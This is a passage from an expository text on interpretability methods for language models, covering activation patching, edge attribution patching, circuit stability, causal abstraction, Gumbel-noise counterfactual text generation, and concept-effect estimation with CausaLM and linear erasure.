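A common choice for v is the difference between two averages, such as the mean activation over positive film reviews minus the mean over negative ones. With α = 1, the edit moves a negative review's activation by about the typical gap between the two groups. With α = 10, it probably moves the activation well outside the range for real reviews. A result at one strength may not hold at another, so papers on steering need to report α. Steering also supports a narrower conclusion than patching. If adding v makes completions more positive, later layers respond to v, but the model may not rely on v when it processes an ordinary review.

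### Which corruption and which metric

Patching can only locate differences between the two prompts. If both name a political leader and ask for a country, patching will find components that distinguish Angela Merkel from Joe Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country. Wong and colleagues write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

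Heimersheim and Nanda show how much this choice matters with a standard test sentence, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". A good model completes it with "Mary", the indirect object.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Expected answer | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
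| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position, since it still comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice | None in particular | Whatever depends on a name appearing twice |

To study how two models answer multiple-choice questions, Wong and colleagues used one corruption that swapped the letter of the correct option and another that swapped its text. They concluded that the models first select an option, soon after the last one in the list, and only later determine its letter. A single corruption that changed both the letter and the text could not have separated these two steps.

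The prompts should also match token by token, because a patch copies a vector from one position to the same position in the other run. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The library uses the preferred answer as the clean text and the rejected one as the corrupted text, and copies activations only up to the length of the shorter answer. This gives researchers plenty of ready-made pairs, but two freely written answers can differ in wording, length and content at the same time, so a large patching effect is weak evidence of which difference mattered.

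Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors that represent its words. This needs no second prompt, but the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than an influential early study used, the model could still produce the right answer, so there was nothing for a patch to restore.

They and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) both recommend the logit difference as the metric. Components mostly add to logits, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. By contrast, adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy does not reflect contributions too small to change the top answer, as in the film review example.

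The logit difference has a weakness too. In the corrupted run, "Rome" has a much higher logit than "Paris", so a patch that breaks the model will lower the logit for "Rome" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately. Some heads also lower the logit difference, so removing them improves the score. A researcher could find half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, and appear to have explained the whole behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem.

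### Restoring one component or removing it

The example above restored a clean value in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, putting a corrupted value into a clean run, is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and the two tests can give opposite results.

Suppose components A and B both carry the information that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower, and the later layers need it from only one of them.

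| Value of A | Value of B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 4.0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | −2.0 |

Removing A from the clean run leaves Y at 4.0, an effect of zero, and so does removing B. A researcher who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But restoring A in the corrupted run takes Y from −2.0 to 4.0, a normalised effect of 1, and so does restoring B. Both sets of results are correct, because either component is sufficient on its own and so neither is necessary. Removing both at once would show this, but GPT-2's 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs would miss the redundancy if there were three interchangeable components.

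If the later layers need both A and B, the pattern reverses. Restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, while removing either one breaks the behaviour. Researchers who test only restoration or only removal will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

Denoising can also miss components that come earlier in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied, but restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Researchers use path patching to see how the parts connect, letting a patched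 value reach only one chosen later component while the others receive the original.

### Backup components and unnatural activations

Real models contain something like the A and B case. When researchers removed the heads that copy the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, other heads that had contributed little partly replaced them. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9. This is the true effect of removing the head from this model, but it understates what the head contributes in a normal run.

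Interventions can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. According to *reward-lens*, zero ablation does this by construction. Patching does it less, since each patched value comes from a real run, but the combination of activations may still be new to the network. For example, one layer may hold an activation from a sentence about Paris while neighbouring layers hold activations from a sentence about Rome. Later layers never received such mixtures in training, so their response may be caused by the mixture itself.

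Even a well-run experiment supports conclusions only about prompts like those it used. A circuit found using the prompt "John gave a bottle of milk to" may not be the one the model uses when the names come from a long novel. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest varying prompts narrowly to find candidate components, then using a wide range of prompts to confirm a hypothesis about them.

### Estimating thousands of patches from gradients

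Patching connections as well as components takes a lot of compute. Each head or other block in a language model adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. A connection, or edge, is one block's contribution to what one later block reads. Measuring every edge exactly takes two runs per edge for each prompt pair, so 30,000 edges and 100 pairs would take six million runs.

Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. If e is the vector an edge carries, the effect of putting its corrupted value into the clean run is approximately

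Y(x′, e(x)) − Y(x′, e(x′)) ≈ (e(x) − e(x′)) · ∂Y/∂e

The last term is the gradient, taken in the clean run, which gives the rate at which Y changes as e changes. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it treats Y as a linear function of e. It takes little compute because one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass (the calculation that also computes gradients in training) cover every edge. Many papers instead report the effect of restoring the clean value, which reverses the sign.

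Networks are not linear, however, so the estimate can be wrong. For example, a neuron might output max(0, m), where m is the value the edge delivers, and pass this output directly to Y. If m is 1 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, the gradient is 1 and the formula gives (−5 − 1) × 1 = −6, but Y actually changes by −1, from 1 to 0. If m is −1 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, the gradient and the estimate are both 0, but Y actually changes by 5.

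Integrated gradients refine the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the first case, the gradient is 1 for a sixth of the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate becomes −6 × 1/6 = −1. In the second, it becomes 6 × 5/6 = 5. Both are correct. The common version moves the whole input between its clean and corrupted values instead of moving one edge, so it is still an approximation in a large network.

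Researchers should therefore confirm the estimates with real patches, testing a sample of low-scoring edges as well as the highest-scoring ones. Testing only the highest-scoring edges would catch errors like the first one but miss errors like the second, where an important edge scored zero.

### How stable circuits are

To build a circuit from these scores, researchers average each edge's score over a set of prompts and keep the edges that pass a threshold. They can then test the circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. A circuit that passes this test may not be the smallest one that would, and a different set of prompts might have produced a different circuit.

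Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the prompts are resampled. They used three standard tasks: the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each model and task, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

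The average index under resampling was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. On average, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Circuits were more stable when the team generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). A resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. Some of the instability under resampling therefore probably comes from having too few prompts.

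Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues also measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by actually patching the edges. An edge's effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean, so even a perfect method would average over quite different values. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Choices that papers often mention only briefly also made a large difference. On the task with years, two settings of the same method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the fine-tuned Llama. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either one. The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker, because the fine-tuned Llama's circuits disagreed with the full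 model on at least 69% of prompts under every setting. This suggests that the search had not found a working circuit for either task.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct. It could also come from noise that more data or better estimates would reduce. They also counted all edges equally, so an unstable circuit might still have a stable core. Their experiments covered only edge attribution patching and its variants, although other methods also average over prompts and apply a cut-off. They tentatively suggest resampling at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8. Readers cannot judge whether a circuit would meet this threshold if a paper presents only one circuit from one dataset. Adopting the suggestion would be a modest step towards the falsifiable and reproducible claims that, as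 Barez and colleagues note, researchers have recently called for.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a claim about the computation. They write down a simple algorithm, match its intermediate variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation for this line of research.

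An interchange intervention checks whether a network matches a candidate algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide, for four items, whether "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false. One candidate algorithm makes each of the two comparisons and then compares the results. On the input A, A, B, C, the first comparison is true and the second is false, so the answer is no. On a second input, D, E, F, F, the first comparison is false. If we put this value into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes yes. The researcher then runs the network on A, A, B, C and overwrites the activations that supposedly hold the first comparison with their values from D, E, F, F. If the network also outputs yes, this swap supports the match between network and algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps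 for which the two give the same answer.

This is activation patching with a stricter test, since the algorithm predicts a particular answer for each swap. The right activations are hard to find because a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore first transform the activation vector h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates of φ(h), then apply the inverse φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The original version allowed only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes. This assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, but there is evidence that some networks store some concepts in other ways.

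Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every network perfectly matches every algorithm for its task. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and must be able to lead to any output. The network needs enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, the proof works because each hidden state identifies the input, so φ can map it to whatever the algorithm would have computed, and φ⁻¹ can then return a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Because φ contains the algorithm, the match can be perfect even if the network does not contain it.

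The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the task with four items, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy in a small network with random weights. The task with John and Mary used Pythia, a family of open language models, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% in untrained models of every size tested. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. But an algorithm that copies the first of the four items stayed at about 50% even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps used were still not powerful enough.

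One reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. Sutter and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem, but point out that the result then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which cannot be derived from causal abstraction itself. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss a variable the network stores nonlinearly, while a match found with nonlinear maps may mean nothing. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled how powerful a probe should be.

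A second reply, which Sutter and colleagues raise themselves, is that the map may not generalise. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs, and they describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. A match that carried over to unfamiliar inputs would therefore be better evidence. But in their experiments they measured accuracy on held-out examples, and untrained models still passed. The test would need inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, such as sentences with a new structure.

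A more practical answer is to compare each result with a control. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began, so their scores don't show what the model had learned. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same pace as the model's ability to do the task. Researchers who report a high interchange accuracy should therefore also report the accuracy of the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network.

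## What the same run would have produced under a change

Researchers usually average the results of patching experiments over many prompts, but developers sometimes need to explain a single case. Suppose a chat model has complied with a harmful request, and its developers want to know whether it would have refused if one of its activations had been different. The model's compliance is the factual outcome, and what it would have done under the change is the counterfactual outcome.

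Developers can run a model on a prompt, run it again with an activation changed, and compare the two results. Nobody can make this comparison for a patient, who either gets the treatment or doesn't.

### Rerunning one case

This works best when the outcome is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Logits are deterministic, apart from small rounding differences. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest logit, so the text is deterministic too. Anyone can then find out how the model would have answered a different prompt by typing that prompt. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone agrees on this.

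For the harmful request, let Y = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure") at the first word of the answer. The figures here are invented. In the original run, Y was −1.0 and the model began with "Sure". The researchers rerun the prompt, but set layer 12's component along a supposed refusal direction to its average over requests that the model refused. Y becomes 1.5, so the effect on this one case is 2.5, and the answer would have begun with "Sorry". The researchers don't need a control group or the ignorability assumption, because they have seen both outcomes for the same unit.

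Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they ask what the model would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation for the Colosseum. They say that ordinary patching changes only layer 5 and lacks the structural model that Pearl's method needs to infer what else led to "Paris" and hold it fixed.

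For logits, this seems too strict. The prompt and the weights determine everything in the run, and researchers have both, so they have no hidden factors to infer and can use the network itself as the structural model. In their own refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that "for this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal", which is all that the rerun above is meant to show. They also treat whether a component was necessary for a particular output as a counterfactual question, which researchers can answer by removing the component and running the prompt again.

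Their caution makes more sense for the conclusions people draw from a rerun. The refusal direction, like the sentiment direction, may mix concepts. The researchers therefore know what would have happened with a different activation vector, but not whether the same thing would have happened if the model had classified the request as harmful.

The result also depends on what the researchers hold fixed and on the request. If they froze some of the later layers at their original values, Y might rise only to −0.2, and the model would still comply. For a request that starts at Y = −6.0, the model would still answer "Sure" after a rise of 2.5, and the same edit might raise Y by less.

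### Reusing the randomness in sampled text

Chat services usually run models at a temperature above zero, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer changes after an edit, the cause could be the edit or chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the two by writing each random choice of token as a fixed calculation plus noise:

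token = argmaxᵥ (ℓᵥ + gᵥ)

Here ℓᵥ is the logit of token v, gᵥ is a random number drawn separately for each token, and argmax picks the token with the highest ℓᵥ + gᵥ. If the random numbers follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)), argmax picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Statisticians call this the Gumbel-max trick.

Suppose a model completing "My favourite colour is" has only three possible next tokens, and an edit to the model raises the logit of "blue" from 2.0 to 3.0.

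| | "blue" | "green" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Logit after the edit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total with the same noise | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

"Green" wins originally, with 2.5. With the same noise after the edit, "blue" wins with 3.1.

Researchers usually have no record of the noise, so they have to infer it from the observed text, which many different values could have produced. If the noise for "green" had been 2.5, for example, its total would have been 3.5, and it would have won both before and after the edit. The method therefore draws noise at random from the values consistent with "green" having won. It first draws the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 2.4. It then draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions restricted to lie below the winning total, and subtracts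 each logit from its total to get the noise.

In this example, 47% of the runs that produced "green" would still produce it after the edit. The edit lowers the probability of "green" from 24.5% to 11.4%. Any noise that lets "green" beat the stronger "blue" after the edit would also have let it beat the weaker "blue" before, so the share is 11.4 / 24.5.

The researchers infer the noise at every position in the original text, then run the edited model on the same prompt and reuse the noise position by position. If the new text is longer, they draw fresh noise for the extra positions. Without an edit, this procedure reproduces the original text word for word, so any difference comes from the edit, given the inferred noise.

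### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test how precise common interventions are. Using MEMIT, which edits facts by making a small change to the weights, they edited one copy of GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another to place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also steered GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B from male towards female biographies, steered Llama towards truthful answers, and compared Llama with its instruction-tuned version.

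For each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, the original model in each pair continued the first five words by up to 25 tokens. The changed model then regenerated each continuation with the same noise. Few of the sentences were related to the interventions, so a precise intervention should have left most of the continuations unchanged.

Edit distance is roughly the share of the text that differs between the two versions. The MEMIT edits were the most precise, with an edit distance of 10–15%. Of the five random examples printed for each MEMIT edit, four were unchanged. In the fifth example for the koala edit, the text placed a species in Switzerland and Italy instead of south-eastern Mexico. Between Llama and its instruction-tuned version, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Such a change is less of a fault in instruction tuning, because developers use it to change a model broadly.

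Edit distance is a crude measure here. One different token changes the input to every later step, so a slight shift in probabilities early in a sentence can change the rest of it. The results are good evidence that these interventions affect unrelated text, but weaker evidence of how much they change the model.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences that mentioned both the museum and Paris. After regeneration, 54.6% put the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The edit probably worked better than this suggests, because three of the thirteen prompts already contained "Paris" and reusing the noise favours the tokens in the original sentence. Other details often changed along with the city. In one sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while the regenerated version attributed it to Pope Hadrian and dated it to 1108. The researchers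 count such changes as side effects or spurious associations, though a museum in Rome might reasonably have a Roman founder.

### An assumption that data cannot settle

A program can sample from the same probabilities without Gumbel noise, for example by drawing one number between 0 and 1 and dividing that range among the tokens in some order. In the colour example, the probabilities of "blue", "green" and "red" are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% before the edit, and 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% after it. If the order is blue, green, red, numbers from 0.665 to 0.910 give "green" before the edit. After the edit, all numbers up to 0.844 give "blue", including 73% of the range that used to give "green".

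The table shows how likely each word would have been after the edit, given that the original run produced "green".

| Sampling method | "blue" | "green" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Same number, order blue, green, red | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Same number, order blue, red, green | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Fresh randomness | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

All of these methods give the same probabilities as one another, both before and after the edit. They differ only in how they pair the two outcomes within a single run. No amount of text sampled from the two models can show which row is right, just as the editor's experiment with pictures could not show which flops would have been hits.

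Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this. They prefer Gumbel noise partly because it is counterfactually stable, although other noise models are too. Stability means that an edit can switch the outcome to another token only if it raises that token's probability relative to the original token's. The third row of the table violates this, because "red" sometimes replaces "green" even though the edit lowered both probabilities by the same factor.

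Their other argument for Gumbel noise comes from Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which every option has a fixed value plus independent noise and the highest total wins. If language models choose tokens this way, with more than two options and the same noise distribution for each, then the noise must be Gumbel. Researchers have long used Thurstone's model for human decisions, but language models need not follow it. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time for changes to the prompt, found that in practice Gumbel noise gave texts closer to the originals than dividing up a range did.

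Beckers argues that there is no hidden noise to recover. If we treat the sampling as truly random, as its designers intend, we can learn nothing from one answer about what a different prompt would have produced. The counterfactual distribution is then the model's output distribution for the new prompt, as in the last row of the table. Anyone who can use the model can estimate it without access to the logits. Beckers works this out only for changed prompts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to edits.

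Computers generate "random" numbers by a deterministic rule, so a developer who had saved the starting number could also replay the exact sequence after making the change. But the answer could then depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the program lists its vocabulary.

The choice of method matters little for an average effect over many answers, because every method gives the same overall probabilities. Reusing noise removes some of the chance variation, and Beckers cites work that used it to compare models with fewer samples. The choice does matter for a claim about one particular answer. Explaining that answer often involves looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Beckers points out that reusing Gumbel noise makes such answers harder to find, because it tends to produce answers close to the original.

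Other applications need the new text to stay close to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) rewrites students' work to show what a better version would look like. It infers noise with which a language model would have produced the student's text, then reuses that noise, multiplied by a factor β, when the model generates a version with a particular score. A larger β keeps the new version closer to the student's text.

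On summaries by school pupils, similarity to the original averaged 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for a method that finds and replaces selected words. But agreement between the intended score and a language model's grading was 0.67, compared with 0.10 for the word-replacement method, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Extra training on graded work contributed to the higher agreement.

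These rewrites may be useful to a teacher, but they do not show what the student would have written, because the student's words did not come from a language model. Setting β to anything other than 1 also has the same effect as changing the temperature, so the new text no longer follows the model's original probabilities.

### When the same token means something else

Reusing noise causes a further problem for agents, which are language models that take actions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal, while options 1 and 3 are cautious. Reusing the noise raises the probability of the token "2", so the agent becomes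 more likely to act recklessly because it was cautious in the original scene.

Their alternative infers the noise behind the meaning of an action instead of the noise behind its tokens. They label each action, here as cautious or courageous, and use the observed label to work out how likely each label would have been in the new scene. They then divide each label's probability among the actions that fit it. Suppose the model gives the three options in the lion scene probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Options 1 and 3 are cautious, so the chance of a cautious action is 0.6. If the agent's caution with the bear raises this to 0.8, options 1 and 3 get 0.4 each and option 2, facing the lion, gets 0.2. The method needs many samples from the model but no access to its internals. It still requires an assumption about the noise behind the labels.

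Pona and colleagues repeated the gender-steering experiment on GPT2-XL with 250 biographies, using the person's profession as the label. The most probable profession after steering differed from the original in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. They also changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and used the emotion of the continuation as the label. For GPT2-XL, the emotion differed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the token-level method. When a language model chose the labels instead, the figures were 27% and 54%. For agents in games, they show only selected scenes, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary text generation.

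The figures are low partly because the method uses the original label to generate the new text and then scores better when the label stays the same. This can also hide real effects that researchers would want to know about. For example, steering towards female biographies might turn surgeons into nurses, but a method designed to preserve the profession will tend to conceal that.

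## Measuring the effect of a concept by changing the embedding

Suppose a company uses a language model to rate job applications, and an auditor wants to know how much an applicant's gender changes the rating. Gender can show in a name, a pronoun or a mention of the women's rowing team, and is not a single word or activation. Researchers call such a property of a text a concept. The treatment is the concept's value, and the outcome is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. The estimand is how those probabilities would change if the same text had a different value of the concept.

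### Raw comparisons and counterfactual pairs

The easiest estimate of a concept's effect is the model's average prediction for texts with the concept minus its average prediction for texts without it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) shows how this estimate can mislead, using the example of a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. A researcher suspects that the classifier relies on adjectives. Journalists use different adjectives for different politicians, so even a classifier that responded only to the politicians' names would give different average scores to articles with and without flattering adjectives. The politician is a confounder, like topic in the example of pictures and shares.

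Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. Somebody rewrites each text so that only the concept changes, and the researcher runs the model on both versions. The difference between the two predictions is the concept's effect for that text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large collection of such pairs. Crowdworkers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every text and gave it a star rating.

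Because people also rated the edited reviews, the pairs show whether the model responds as readers do. On average, changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars and a fine-tuned model's prediction by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the model's prediction more than the human rating.

Researchers can also use such effects to check chat models' explanations. *Walk the Talk* (2025) compares each concept's effect on a model's answer to a question with how often the model's explanations mention that concept. A model would do badly on this test if its answers depended on gender but its explanations never mentioned it.

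Written pairs take a lot of work to produce. Abraham and colleagues needed almost 12,800 edited texts to cover four concepts in one kind of document. Some concepts are also very hard to edit on their own. For example, nobody can turn a film review into a saucepan review without changing anything else.

### Training a copy of the model to forget

When Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM, text generators could not reliably rewrite a text to change one concept, so CausaLM changes the model's representation of the text instead. It uses BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns a text into embeddings for a classifier to use. BERT is pretrained to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM measures the effect of gender on a classifier that predicts a person's mood as follows.

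1. Take a copy of BERT and continue its training on the same two tasks, with two small classifiers attached. One predicts the treated concept, gender, and the other predicts a control concept, such as race, that might confound the comparison.
2. Train both small classifiers to predict as well as they can, but reverse the training signal that BERT receives from the gender classifier. BERT's weights then change in ways that make gender harder to predict and race easier.
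3. Train one mood classifier on this copy's embeddings and another on those of an ordinary BERT, then compare their predictions on the same test texts.

The copy's weights minimise

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λL_treated

where each term is the error on one task and λ sets how hard the training pushes the copy to forget. The estimated effect over n texts is

Effect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − p′ₖ(xᵢ)|

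where pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability of class k for text xᵢ with the ordinary BERT, and p′ₖ(xᵢ) is its probability with the copy that forgot the concept.

Here are three reviews with invented probabilities, for a sentiment classifier and a copy that has forgotten adjectives.

| Review | P(positive), P(negative) with ordinary BERT | With the forgetting copy | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
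| A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10 |

The estimated effect is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30. With two classes, every shift counts twice, because any change in "positive" comes with an equal and opposite change in "negative".

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the effect. Adjectives raised the probability of "positive" by 0.20 for review A and 0.05 for review C, but lowered it by 0.20 for review B, so on average they raised it by about 0.017. An auditor would need to know the direction, because a hiring model that lowers every woman's chances by 0.15 gets the same score, 0.30, as one that lowers half of them by 0.15 and raises the other half by 0.15.

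### How close the estimates came

Feder and colleagues tested the method on data for which they could also calculate a reference effect. For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from 42 templates and made counterfactuals by swapping names and pronouns. For adjectives, they used product and film reviews and had a program delete every adjective. They made three versions of each dataset, varying the correlation between the concept and the correct label from little or none, to weak, to stronger. The table gives the first and last versions.

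| Concept | Correlation with the label | True effect | CausaLM | Raw comparison | Linear projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Little | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives | Stronger | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Little | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Little | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | Stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

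CausaLM's largest error in the nine experiments was 0.039, which is small relative to large effects but not to small ones. Its estimate for race in the first version was more than three times the true effect. Chance disagreements probably inflate the estimate, because two classifiers trained separately will disagree slightly on almost every text and absolute differences cannot cancel out.

Part of the raw comparison's shortfall in the table comes from the order of the arithmetic, not from confounding. For the true effect and for CausaLM, Feder and colleagues took the absolute value for each text before averaging, but for the raw comparison they averaged first. In the example with three reviews, averaging first would turn 0.30 into about 0.03 with the same predictions.

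For gender and race, the true effect and the estimate also measure different changes. The true effect comes from switching a man to a woman or the reverse, whereas CausaLM removes gender altogether. If removal left each prediction halfway between the male and female versions, the estimate would be half the true effect. But all three gender estimates were somewhat too high, so they may be close to the true effects partly because errors cancel. Feder and colleagues list the mismatch between switching and removing as a limitation.

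A more serious problem is that retraining changes more than the concept. The copy's weights differ from the original's throughout, and its mood classifier learned from different embeddings. Without information about gender, that classifier may rely more on other cues, such as emotional words. The method therefore compares two different models, but the auditor wanted to know what one model would do with a different text.

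Feder and colleagues checked the copy by training new classifiers on its embeddings. These classifiers could predict gender only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2–10 percentage points. The estimates were very similar when the comparison model had received ordinary further training on the same texts, so the extra training alone was not the main cause. But the forgetting could still have damaged concepts that nobody tested. Researchers could estimate this damage by making another copy forget something irrelevant and measuring the resulting "effect".

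The forgetting copy is useful in practice even if the estimate is imperfect. When gender had the stronger correlation with mood in the training data but little or none in the test data, a classifier built on the copy was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for one built on ordinary BERT.

### Removing a concept by linear projection

Researchers can also edit the embeddings without changing the encoder's weights. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called the general approach "amnesic probing". Unlike steering, it removes information and measures how the predictions change. LEACE, a later method, calculates the edit in one step. It removes all the linear information about a concept while changing the embeddings as little as possible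 (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, *LIBERTy*, 2026).

These methods rely on the model storing the concept linearly. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept precisely as a linear map A, where every text with the value b of that concept has an embedding Z that satisfies AZ = b. Experiments suggest that many concepts roughly fit this definition. If a model also stores part of a concept nonlinearly, linear removal can leave that part behind.

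Even perfect linear removal can give the wrong effect when concepts are correlated. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers. The first, g, is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The second, o, is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Half the texts are about women, 90% of the women are nurses, and 90% of the men are surgeons. Setting g to zero does not fully remove gender, because o alone still predicts it correctly 90% of the time. LEACE would therefore also replace o with o − 0.8g, where 0.8 is the correlation between g and o.

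| Person | o before | o after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.8 |
| Female surgeon | −1 | −1.8 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −0.2 |

The average of o is now zero for both women and men, so no linear classifier can use o to tell them apart. But removing gender also changes the output of a classifier that ignores gender and only recognises texts about nursing, with logit 2o. For a female nurse, the logit falls from 2 to 0.4 and the probability from 88% to 60%. The true effect of gender on this classifier is zero, because rewriting the text to be about a man would leave o at 1.

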